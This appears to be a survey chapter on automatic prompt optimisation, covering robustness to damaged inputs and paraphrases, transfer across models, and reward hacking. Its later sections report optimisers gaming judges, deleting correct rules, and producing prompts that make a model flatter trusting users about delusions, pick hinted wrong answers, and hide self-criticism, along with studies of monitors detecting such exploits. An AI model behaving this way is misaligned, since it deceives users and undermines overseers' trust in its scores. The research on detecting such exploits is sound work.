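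| Test | What the tester changes | What a failure means in use |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing the input | The customer's e-mail, while the prompt stays the same | Some customers get wrong results from the first day, although nobody has changed the system |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | The wording of the instruction | Accuracy may fall when someone edits the prompt or pastes it into a template |
| Replacing the task or task model | The task or the model, while the prompt stays the same | The developer has to test again, and perhaps search again, before switching |

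Perturbed inputs are usually the most urgent problem, because a developer controls the prompt and can often choose when to change models, but can't control how customers type.

### BATprompt and damaged inputs

In *Robustness-aware Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts on nine kinds of perturbation. They introduced typos, changed letters and added stray characters. They also replaced words with synonyms, deleted words that carry little meaning and added neutral ones. The other three perturbations were adding a meaningless social-media handle, paraphrasing sentences and altering the syntax. With hand-written prompts, stray characters and handles barely affected classification, but the other seven perturbations clearly lowered accuracy.

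Their method, BATprompt, borrows from adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to make it fail. It starts from a hand-written prompt and runs for five rounds:

1. The program picks three or five clean examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites them, with instructions to keep the meaning but make a language model do badly.
2. The program discards rewrites that stray too far from the original, measured by the number of changed characters or by similarity of meaning. It keeps those on which the current prompt scores worst.
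3. GPT-3.5 Turbo compares the damaged examples with the originals and summarises how they differ.
4. It uses the summary to write an improved prompt and some paraphrases of it. The program keeps the version with the best total score across the kinds of perturbation.

The program adds surface errors one after another to the same text, so "I like apple" becomes "I lide apple" and then "I lide apple.@jjs". Changes such as synonyms and new syntax interfere with one another, so it applies each one to a separate copy. In the shop example, the search might add errors to an e-mail until the prompt misses "ordr nubmer 48213", then add a rule to the prompt that customers may misspell the labels.

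The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on six classification datasets after perturbation.

| Prompt | Typos, stray characters and handles | Changes of words and syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| Search on already perturbed examples | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| BATprompt without the attack step | 72.1% | 69.2% |
| BATprompt | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The attack step clearly helps the search, but BATprompt's lead over a hand-written prompt was only one or two points. The lead was larger for summaries. When letters in the input were altered, BATprompt scored 21.7 on word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 14.6 for the hand-written prompt. But BATprompt also clearly led on unaltered text, so much of this gain probably comes from a better summarising instruction.

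EvoPrompt, which creates new prompts by combining and mutating old ones, averaged only about 50% on the same classification data. On the TREC questions it scored 1.5%, whereas the hand-written prompt scored 46% to 50%. Typos can't explain such a low score. Shi and colleagues found that the prompt was confusingly worded and left out some of the labels. EvoPrompt's developers had optimised the prompt on a different model, Alpaca-7B, so a failure to carry over to a new model appears in the results as a failure on damaged inputs.

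An extended version of the study, which calls the method PGO, also compares it with three optimisers that infer the task from examples. With GPT-4o mini, on text with altered words and syntax, PGO averaged 72.4%, against 35.0% for APE, 44.6% for InstructZero and 24.5% for INSTINCT. The other three all scored below 1% on TREC, probably because their prompts failed to specify the categories. The paper prints the same figures for PGO as scores on clean text in one table and on text with typos in another, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy each prompt loses when the text is altered.

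### Measuring the loss on small models

To measure that loss, an experimenter has to run the same prompt on clean and damaged copies of the same inputs. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, did this on three reasoning benchmarks, using Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy before and after they deleted 15% of the words at random. (PromptWizard is an optimiser that repeatedly criticises and rewrites its prompts.)

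| Prompt | Clean input | 15% of words deleted | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 63.7% | 40.2% | 23.5 |
| EvoPrompt | 59.8% | 32.4% | 27.4 |
| OPRO | 57.5% | 29.2% | 28.3 |
| PromptWizard | 48.8% | 20.4% | 28.4 |
| POaaS | 66.0% | 47.6% | 18.4 |

The three optimisers' prompts started lower than the unoptimised prompt and then lost four or five points more. Replacing words with unrelated ones produced the same pattern. Deletion is a harsh test because a maths problem missing a number may no longer be solvable, but this affects every prompt equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

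POaaS repairs the user's text before the task model reads it, rather than searching for a better prompt. One specialist model corrects errors, another rephrases and a third adds at most three relevant facts. The system leaves well-written text alone and rejects repairs that change too much or lose a name or number. The last check matters to the shop because a wrongly changed order number would be worse than a typo. With 10% of words deleted, the whole system raised the smaller model's accuracy by 7.0 points. The error-correcting specialist alone raised it by 5.8 points, and the other two together raised it by 0.6. The repairs took about a second per query.

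### Typing errors on newer models

Even strong models make more mistakes when the input contains typing errors. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 among others, found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models, though Opus 4.5 was relatively robust to padding in the prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with simulated typing slips. The model's accuracy in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, fell by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop of any leading model in the study. The effect was greatest on GSM8K's maths problems, where a single damaged word or number can change the calculation.

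More thinking made the loss larger for GPT-5.4, although that test used samples of only 100. This conflicts with *Brittlebench*, which ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking and treats its scores as a lower bound, on the assumption that more thinking would help. Neither study tested optimised prompts, so their results show that the problem persists in newer models but not whether a BATprompt search would reduce it.

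### TARE and textual sharpness

TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving) deals with changes to the prompt instead of the input. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, took the idea from a way of training neural networks that favours weights whose near neighbours also work well. They write L(p) for the average loss of prompt p, which for right-or-wrong answers is the share it gets wrong. The neighbourhood B(p, ρ) contains every prompt p′ whose meaning lies within a distance ρ of p. The sharpness-aware loss is the loss of the worst prompt in that neighbourhood:

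L_S(p, ρ) = max over p′ in B(p, ρ) of L(p′).

The search looks for the prompt with the lowest L_S. A prompt is "sharp" if L_S(p, ρ) is much higher than L(p), meaning that a harmless-looking paraphrase can perform much worse than the prompt itself. The formula resembles distributionally robust optimisation, except that the worst case is a wording of the prompt instead of a mix of inputs.

In practice, a language model writes the paraphrases under instructions to make minor changes and keep the intent. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depends on how much that model changes a prompt when instructed to make "minor" changes, and ρ is not a measured distance.

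Each round has an inner search for a harmful paraphrase and an outer search for a better prompt:

1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt and tries to find versions that might do worse.
2. The task model runs them on three training examples, and the program picks the paraphrase with the highest loss.
3. The optimiser model sees the current prompt, this worst paraphrase, both losses and written feedback on the paraphrase's mistakes. It then proposes a revision of the current prompt.
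4. The program tests three new paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the revision. It prefers the prompt whose worst paraphrase has the lower loss.
5. It accepts the change only if the new prompt's worst paraphrase also does at least as well on validation data as the old one's.

The paper's example is a prompt for counting objects that asks for only the final number. One paraphrase changes "count" to "tally". If this made the task model return a list of tally marks, the optimiser might specify that the answer must be a single number in digits, which would protect the prompt against other rewordings too.

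With these settings, a round takes 27 answers from the task model, or 324 over twelve rounds, before any validation. Three examples are very few for identifying a bad paraphrase. If every paraphrase produced the right answer 80% of the time and errors were independent, at least one of the three paraphrases would produce a wrong answer in 87% of rounds. The optimiser will therefore sometimes revise a prompt because a paraphrase failed by chance, and the validation check has to catch the revisions that don't help.

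A variant called ATARE divides the prompt into constraints (such as the output format), method (such as thinking step by step) and style. Wan and colleagues found that prompts are most likely to break when a constraint is reworded, so ATARE makes only subtle changes to constraints and larger ones to style. This avoids paraphrases that drop the format rule. But it also means that the search tests the most fragile sentences least severely, even though someone editing the prompt may change them freely.

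### What TARE gained

The experiments covered three BBH tasks and GSM8K, with five task models: GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and paraphrases. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over all ten combinations of task model and prompt-writing model.

| Task | Plain request to think step by step | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
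|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 84.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Working out a free time in a schedule | 87.4% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 75.0% | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

On average, TARE scored 2.6 points higher than TextGrad, and ATARE scored 3.6 points higher. The largest gain was 14.0 points, for ATARE with Llama 3 8B on shuffled objects. Each BBH test set has only 100 questions, so a gain of two or three points for one model is weak evidence by itself. But neither version scored below TextGrad in any of the 40 comparisons, so the advantage is probably real.

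These figures measure how well each final prompt works as written. Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts also stay accurate when reworded, but their main comparison does not test paraphrases of the final prompts. A direct test would be to reword the TARE and TextGrad prompts in the same ways and compare how much accuracy each loses.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from looking for the worst paraphrase. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only slightly when either stage used one paraphrase instead of three, even though that stage could then no longer pick the worst. TARE also checks each revision more thoroughly than TextGrad does, which could explain part of its lead.

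### When the best single score is misleading

The following invented figures show why a developer might reject the highest-scoring prompt. The shop has tested two prompts, each in its original wording and in three paraphrases.

| | Own wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 92% | 90% | 72% | 84% | 84.5% | 72% |
| Prompt B | 88% | 88% | 86% | 90% | 88% | 86% |

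An ordinary optimiser selects A because it compares only the scores of the prompts as written, while TARE selects B. B is safer if colleagues will edit the prompt, because an edit to A could lower its score by 20 points.

If the deployed prompt never changes, the shop will never use the paraphrase that scores 72%, and only the true accuracy of the exact wording matters. The paraphrases still provide some evidence about that accuracy, because A's 92% may be partly luck. If each figure comes from a separate set of fifty e-mails, a standard correction for luck, which moves a score towards the average for its group, lowers A from 92% to about 90% and leaves B at 88%. A may therefore still be the better prompt. The shop could check this by testing both exact wordings on several hundred more e-mails, which would cost no more than a TARE search.

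However, few deployed prompts stay exactly the same. A template may insert the date, a customer's name or a list of products, so the model receives slightly different text each time. The provider may also update the model without changing its name. TARE's experiments tested neither change. The experiments do give some reason to use the method for a fixed prompt, since the gains in the table are for prompts in their exact final wording.

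### Which edits help which tasks

An optimised prompt may fail on a new task because an edit that helped on the old task hurts performance on the new one. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such edits in the logs of MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA. The task models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The 11 benchmarks covered common sense, maths, logic, sequential tasks and questions that need several facts.

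Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 and the change in accuracy from the first prompt to the second. They used another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA as a rougher check. GPT-4o scored every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity and irrelevant content. A separate program searched the inserted text for set phrases, such as "make sure to" or "briefly".

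Simply comparing edits with and without a feature would be misleading, because optimisers don't make edits at random. Suppose an optimiser adds warnings to 80 of 100 weak prompts and to 20 of 100 strong ones. With or without a warning, weak prompts gain 6 points after editing and strong prompts gain 1. Edits with warnings then gain 5 points on average and edits without them gain 2, although the warnings have no effect.

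Gong and Wen correct for this with propensity weights. They first estimate e(X), the probability that an edit adds the feature, given what they know about the earlier prompt. This includes its length, number of worked examples, room for improvement, optimiser, task model, dataset and step in the search. Each edit then gets the weight

w = T · P(T = 1) / e(X) + (1 − T) · P(T = 0) / (1 − e(X)),

where T is 1 if the edit adds the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the overall share of edits of each kind. Unusual cases count for more. In the example, a strong prompt that gets a warning has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a weak one that gets a warning has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Both weighted averages become 3.5 points, and the false effect disappears.

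Four of the 75 associations they tested survived a correction for the number of tests.

| Edit | Task | Difference in gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant content | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points | One dataset |
| More requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 points | One dataset |
| Phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points | Two datasets, but mostly MultiArith |
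| Phrases such as "briefly" and "simple" | Logic puzzles | −8.3 points | Two datasets |

According to the paper's conclusion, each of the four results comes from at least two datasets, but its appendix lists only one for each of the first two rows. The arithmetic result also calls for caution. Before weighting, the difference was 27.7 points on MultiArith but only 1.9 on GSM8K, where just 14 edits added such phrases. The models already got 97% of the arithmetic problems right on average, so an edit could lower accuracy much more than raise it.

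Some of Gong and Wen's supporting evidence is weaker than they suggest. They use a prompt's word count as a proxy for irrelevant content, yet on the letter-joining task longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points and more irrelevant content with a loss of 6.0. When they used the associations to predict whether optimisation would succeed on a group of tasks they had left out, the predictions were worse than chance.

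### Why the logs cannot settle the cause

Propensity weights can only correct for what the researchers measured, and the logs don't record everything that influenced the optimiser's choice. For example, an optimiser may add "make sure to check the sign" because it has just read several wrong answers. If those failures also make the next prompt likely to do badly, the phrase will look harmful even if it has no effect. Optimisers also make several changes at once. Requests for step-by-step reasoning and phrases such as "make sure to" appeared together in 24% of the pairs, so the harm may come from the combination or from something else in the same edit.

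A small experiment in the same paper shows how much an association in the logs can differ from the effect of a deliberate change. In the logs, inserting phrases about step-by-step reasoning was associated with a loss of 4.8 points on maths, although this was not statistically significant after the correction. Gong and Wen then added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt and tested it on 25 GSM8K questions with a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 28% to 60%. Their request also specified how to mark the final answer, so it was not the same edit as those in the logs. To find out whether "make sure to" does harm, a researcher would have to add it to a random half of otherwise identical prompts and compare the results.

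The study also did not try finished prompts from one task on another. It offers hypotheses about why prompts fail to transfer, such as that warnings don't help with arithmetic. A developer can easily test these by deleting the relevant sentence and running the prompt again.

### Moving a finished prompt to another model

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) directly tests a change of model. The task was to correct grammar with as few changes as possible. The researchers optimised the same starting prompt separately for Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then ran each of the four optimised prompts on all four models. They measured F0.5, a score that penalises needless corrections more than missed errors.

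Optimising the prompt for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.74 to 52.28. With the prompt optimised for Gemini, the same model scored only 23.64, because it missed most of the errors it should have corrected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Qwen3-8B processed texts in batches of five, its best batch size, with its own prompt and in batches of fifteen with the Gemini prompt. Even so, a drop of almost 29 points is a strong reason to test a prompt before reusing it on another model.

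GEPA's prompts kept most of their benefit when moved from Qwen3 8B to the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini. Prompts may transfer more easily from a weak model to a strong one than the reverse, but this is not a rule. Prompts that Learning from Contrastive Prompts produced for Claude 3 Sonnet still worked, unmodified, on the weaker Haiku.

Repeating the prompt search on a new model may also require a different optimiser. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran six optimisers on eight recent models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash writing the prompts, and the best optimiser varied by model. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved six of the eight models. Optimisation also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 but overtook both. A developer who compares models with a single fixed prompt may therefore choose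 the wrong model.

### When a small model optimises its own prompts

Some developers run everything on a phone or another private device, so one small model has to both write and use the prompts. In Shim and colleagues' experiments, optimising prompts this way lowered accuracy even on clean text. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy was 70.1% for the unoptimised prompts, 66.1% for EvoPrompt, 63.5% for OPRO and 54.9% for PromptWizard. PromptWizard's worst result was on BBH, where accuracy fell from 51.8% to 18.6%. All three optimisers also led to more false statements in the models' answers, as judged by GPT-5.

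Shim and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the optimised prompts. With the three-billion-parameter model, the optimisers added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to each request, compared with 48 for POaaS. Outputs were limited to 512 tokens, so a prompt that encouraged long reasoning may have used up the limit before the model reached its answer. The unoptimised prompts were also strong, with three worked examples for BBH and eight for GSM8K. The comparison favours POaaS in one respect, because its specialists had extra training for their tasks while the rival optimisers had to use the unmodified Llama models.

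Later studies found similar failures on newer small models. In *APO-DD* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B optimised its own prompts for separating tangled conversations in a group chat, and some of them scored below the seed prompt. Using the stronger Qwen3.8-Flash as the optimiser improved the average. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested models that send each query to the right system or reject it. GEPA lowered Qwen3.5 0.8B's score from 60.35 to 48.92, while a few worked examples raised it to 67.79.

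Small models don't always fail at this, since GEPA made large gains with Qwen3-8B. The risk depends on the optimiser and the task as well as the model's size. If the data is allowed to leave the device during development, a stronger model can write the prompt for the small one to run. The developer should still run every candidate on the small model during the search, because the Gemini prompt that failed on Qwen3-8B also came from a stronger model.

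### Tests of preference-based and contrastive methods

Experiments on BATprompt, TARE and POaaS compared them with methods such as EvoPrompt, TextGrad and OPRO, but not with APOHF, PrefPO or the Prompt Duel Optimizer. The results therefore don't show how well preference-based prompts hold up under typing errors or paraphrasing. Among methods that learn from people's preferences, BPO has the best evidence of working across different models, because its rewriter improved the responses of every model in its main tests.

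Contrastive methods have had more testing. Li and colleagues ran prompts from Learning from Contrastive Prompts on new models, and Davari and colleagues did the same with TRAS, but neither team tested the effect of typing errors. BATprompt and TARE also learn from contrasts in a loose sense, since BATprompt compares clean inputs with damaged ones and TARE compares a prompt with its worst-scoring paraphrase. A paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning, so any real difference in score must come from the wording, whereas unrelated good and bad prompts may also differ in meaning.

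A developer can add the missing input test to a preference-based search by damaging some of the e-mails, for example with typos, before the task model reads them. The judge should still see the clean e-mails. Otherwise it may misread a typo in the same way as the task model and prefer the wrong answer.

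## When the optimiser games its score

A judge that occasionally misreads an e-mail does little harm if its mistakes favour no particular prompt. But some mistakes consistently favour one kind of output, and an optimiser keeps any wording that raises the score, whether or not the outputs have improved.

Suppose the shop has no answer key, and a program gives an output a point if the JSON parses and neither field is empty. With one prompt, the model leaves the date empty when the e-mail doesn't mention one. With another, it guesses a likely date instead. Private customers mention a date in 80% of their e-mails and business customers in 40%. If the model makes no other mistakes and its guesses are always wrong, the two prompts do as follows.

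| Prompt | Score, private customers | Actually right, private customers | Score, business customers | Actually right, business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves missing dates empty | 80% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Always supplies a date | 100% | 80% | 100% | 40% |

An optimiser working on private customers' e-mails picks the second prompt, which raises the score by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 20. When business customers' e-mails arrive, the score stays perfect while accuracy drops to 40%. Gaming the score is therefore also a robustness problem, since the trick works under only one scoring rule and the harm it does depends on the mix of inputs. A person who checked the dates against the e-mails would rank the prompts in the opposite order.

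Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes Ĵ for the average of the score that the optimiser sees and J for the average of the reward that the user wants. The sign of overoptimisation is a step from prompt p to prompt p′ for which

Ĵ(p′) > Ĵ(p) and J(p′) < J(p).

An exploit can also raise Ĵ without changing J. But a wrong score can be harmless. If a judge scores every output one point too high, it still ranks the prompts correctly and the optimiser still picks the best one. Wahi adds that an exploit does more harm in a saved prompt than in a single conversation, because the prompt applies it to every later input.

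### Stricter rules than the user asked for

Singhal and colleagues looked for prompt hacking in the prompts that PrefPO and TextGrad produced for the 148 rule-bound requests of IFEval-Hard. When one request called for "at least 50" sentences, TextGrad's prompt specified "exactly 65". Other prompts lowered a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that nobody had asked to ban. Specifying 65 sentences helps the score because a model that aims for 65 is unlikely to fall short of 50. But it rules out a good answer of 55 or 90 sentences, and if the user later raises the minimum to 70, any answer that follows the prompt will fail.

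To count such cases, Singhal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each prompt with its criteria and asked whether the prompt restricted the form of the answer more than the criteria did. They took the majority of three verdicts. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO that tells the optimiser model to change as little as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Average length, relative to the original | Passed all twenty runs |
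|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | 1.0 | 0% (by selection) |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |

The judge flagged 19 of the original requests (12.8%), which no optimiser had touched. One was for business ideas for developing regions, with the response in English. None of the criteria requires English, so the judge counted this as an unnecessary restriction. Singhal and colleagues therefore advise readers to compare the rates with one another and not to take any of them at face value. TextGrad raised the rate by 73 points from the baseline, and PrefPO raised it by 24.

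The comparison depends on a single model's judgement, and no person checked its verdicts. The model judged each prompt three times and was unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but this only shows that it is consistent. It also had instructions to examine every line, and TextGrad's prompts had about three times as many lines, so some of the difference may come from length.

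A flagged prompt also did not necessarily lead to worse answers. Singhal and colleagues say that such hacks degrade responses in ways the score doesn't measure, but they did not compare the quality of the responses. Some extra strictness can be a sensible safety margin, since a writer with a limit of 300 words may well aim for 280, and the reader loses nothing. The 86% is best read as the share of TextGrad's prompts that narrowed the task, and only some of those would have bothered a user.

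Avoiding the tricks may mean passing fewer requests. PrefPO-Minimal had the lowest rate of hacking and also passed the fewest requests, although the confidence intervals for the two versions of PrefPO overlap.

### Long prompts and what people think of them

TextGrad's prompt for the poem about two people in a coffee shop, which had to end with a fixed question, has 4,002 characters, compared with 350 for PrefPO's and 302 for PrefPO-Minimal's. TextGrad's prompt bans quotation marks, apostrophes and contractions, which makes dialogue hard to write. It also bans accented letters, so "café" has to be written "cafe". Most of the rest is a checklist for the model to run before it answers, including a check on the numerical code of the final question mark. All three prompts passed all twenty runs, so the score did not penalise TextGrad's for its length or its extra rules.

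TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the original length, counting every prompt it generated and not just those it finally selected. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the study measured only the best prompts, TextGrad's reached about 10,000 characters. In MIPROv2's, 34% of the text was repetitive, compared with 1.4% in PrefPO's. Some of that repetition is unavoidable because MIPROv2's worked examples repeat the same format.

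Singhal and colleagues also asked 16 researchers and engineers at their own company, Distyl AI, to rate prompts for ten of the requests without knowing which method had written them. The 0-to-6 scale covered how readable the prompt was, how well it specified the task and how easy it would be to maintain. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 and TextGrad's 2.60, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.17. GPT-4.1 gave similar averages of 3.77 and 2.77, though its scores for individual prompts correlated only modestly with the human ones. Most people would probably rather maintain a 350-character prompt than a 4,002-character one, but ten requests and raters who disagreed this much can't show how much better PrefPO's prompts are in general.

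### Prompts that suit one judge

An optimiser can also exploit a judge's bias. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In one compliance task, an agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge gave great weight to certain technical terms, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. A judge without that bias would have had no reason to give the new prompt a higher score.

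In that case the search found the weakness by itself, but in others an error elsewhere in the system misled it. One optimiser was rewriting the instructions of a judge that scored software from 1 to 5, to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's resulting output and silently recorded a 3 for everything. The reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser chose the prompt with the placeholder as the winner. A person noticed the problem during an audit.

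In another case, a data-processing fault labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to fix this apparent mistake.

Tuning a judge can also fit it too closely to a few examples. Wahi's team tuned the code-quality judge on 15 directories of code until its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores for 51.9%. If it still matched the same 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

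Overfitting is the obvious explanation for the drop, but labelling errors may also account for part of it. Senior engineers had scored only the first 15 directories. A language model tuned on their scores had labelled the other 39, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with that model.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring guide never raised exact agreement on the 54 directories above the initial 46.3%. The team then required the judge to give its reasons before its score, which raised the number of matches from 23 to 28, or 51.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain needs repeating before anyone relies on its size.

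Wahi's account is a field report on systems that outsiders cannot examine. Its test sets have 9 to 100 cases, and its models all come from one family. It is good evidence that these failures happen in real use, but it can't show how often.

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) provides similar evidence from a controlled experiment on free-text answers to law exam questions. When the same judge guided the search and scored the result, optimisation raised scores by 2.79 to 6.74 points. When a panel of judges guided the search and individual judges scored the result, the gain shrank to 0.99 points with Qwen3-32B as the judge and became a loss of 0.78 with DeepSeek-V3. Much of the usual gain may therefore come from fitting prompts to one judge's preferences. But the panel may also have given the optimiser less useful guidance, which would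 have led to worse prompts. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Gains don't always depend on the judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* reports that the Prompt Duel Optimizer still beat SPO when four other models did the scoring. Lumer and colleagues compared the judges of their research agent with a person who labelled 48 claim-citation pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judge of citation relevance agreed with the person 77.8% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance given how often each of them gave each verdict (a kappa of 0.23). But the judge was too strict in all ten disagreements, so its mistakes had not inflated the score.

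### Reading the exploit in the prompt

An exploit found by a prompt optimiser should appear somewhere in the prompt, whereas one learned through reinforcement learning is stored in weights that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards to test whether a monitor could find the exploits in the prompt.

| Task | What earns the flawed reward | What earns the true reward |
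|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions, half of them with a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer where there is a hint, otherwise the right answer | The right answer every time |
| Targeted Sycophancy: users ask whether a delusional idea is true | Agreement with users whose history shows that they trust AI uncritically, and a sensible reply to sceptical users | A sensible reply to everyone |
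| Word Chain: link two words through common phrases, then list the weaknesses of each link | A short chain that a grader accepts after reading the model's comments on it | Half for the chain judged without comments, half for honest self-criticism |

The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one set of experiments, GEPA optimised its prompt, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus as the optimiser model. In the other, reinforcement learning changed Qwen's weights.

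The hacking rate is the share of responses that use the exploit, out of the test examples where it is possible. Monitor recall is the share of those hacking responses for which a monitor, GPT-5, finds the exploit described in the text it reads. The monitor reads the optimised prompt for GEPA and the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers) for the retrained model. If a model uses the exploit in 80 of 100 possible cases and the monitor finds it described for 60 of those 80, the hacking rate is 80% and the recall is 75%.

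Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the exploit more reliably than the chains of thought did in all three tasks. The gap was largest in Word Chain, where recall at high hacking rates was 0.93 for prompts from searches with instructions to look for exploits, 0.32 for prompts from ordinary GEPA and 0.01 for chains of thought. In Targeted Sycophancy, recall from the chains of thought was 0.45 for the models that hacked most. A second monitor, Claude Opus 5, more readily counted vague remarks as descriptions of the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that it would have raised the 0.45 to about 0.75, still below the figure for prompts. The gap in Hinted MMLU was smaller because Qwen tends to mention the hints anyway.

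The prompts are often blunt. The best one for Word Chain tells the model to call every link valid and never express doubt about its answer. With this prompt, Qwen hacked in 92% of cases, earning a flawed reward of 0.63 and a true reward of 0.24. The best prompt for Targeted Sycophancy tells the model to sort users into believers and sceptics, cite quantum physics in support of the believers' ideas, and tell the sceptics that there is no evidence. For questions that marked the wrong answer with a black square, the best prompt tells the model to choose the square, and Qwen did so every time.

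Instructions like these are less ambiguous than a chain of thought, which may mention the hint without making clear that the model is relying on it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 disagreed on 4.2% of the prompts they both read and on 18.0% of the chains of thought. Two people also labelled 120 of the automatic verdicts on whether hacking occurred and whether it was described. They agreed with the automatic judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time.

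False alarms were rare except in Hinted MMLU, where the monitor flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that caused little hacking. Most of the flagged prompts did contain the exploit, but Qwen had not followed it. These prompts told Qwen to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, while the user's message told it not to "anchor" on that answer. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction in one test, the flawed reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A person therefore can't tell whether the model will follow a prompt just by reading it.

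### Deleting the exploit

Once the exploit is visible, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor, giving it a description of the exploit and instructions to keep everything else. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, for example, it cut the rules for flattering trusting users and applied the advice for sceptical users to everyone. In all three tasks, editing lowered the hacking rate and the flawed reward and raised the true reward.

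| Prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised by GEPA | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited with a description of this exploit | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 43.4% | 0.412 |

Half of the true reward in Word Chain is the share of responses with honest self-criticism, which equals the share that do not hack. The other half, the quality of the chains, must therefore have gone from about 0.25 to 0.23. Editing restored the self-criticism while barely lowering the quality of the chains, so the whole gain in true reward came from the self-criticism.

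The last row matters more to a developer who doesn't know what to look for. With only a general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". The users' messages all ask for a critique, but the editor had not seen them, so the line looked like a harmless formatting choice. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one, because telling people what they want to hear looks wrong even to an editor that has never seen the task.

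Long prompts are harder to edit because a reader can't tell which instructions have any effect. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide prompts into pieces and try removing different combinations, keeping the versions that best balanced length and reward. The Word Chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its flawed reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65. In every task, prompts could lose more than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward, with the exploit still spelled out. A developer could shorten one of TextGrad's 4,000-character prompts the same way before asking anyone to review it.

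### What a reader can miss

The high recall comes largely from searches designed to expose reward hacking. Three of the four versions of GEPA in the experiments told the optimiser model to write any reward-hacking strategy into the prompt, because the models had seemed to avoid suggesting one. Ordinary GEPA, without this instruction, did about as well in Hinted MMLU. In each of the other two tasks, only one ordinary run reached a hacking rate above 60%, so the recall of 0.32 in Word Chain comes from the prompts of a single search. A developer's optimiser will normally lack this instruction, so it may find fewer exploits and describe them less explicitly.

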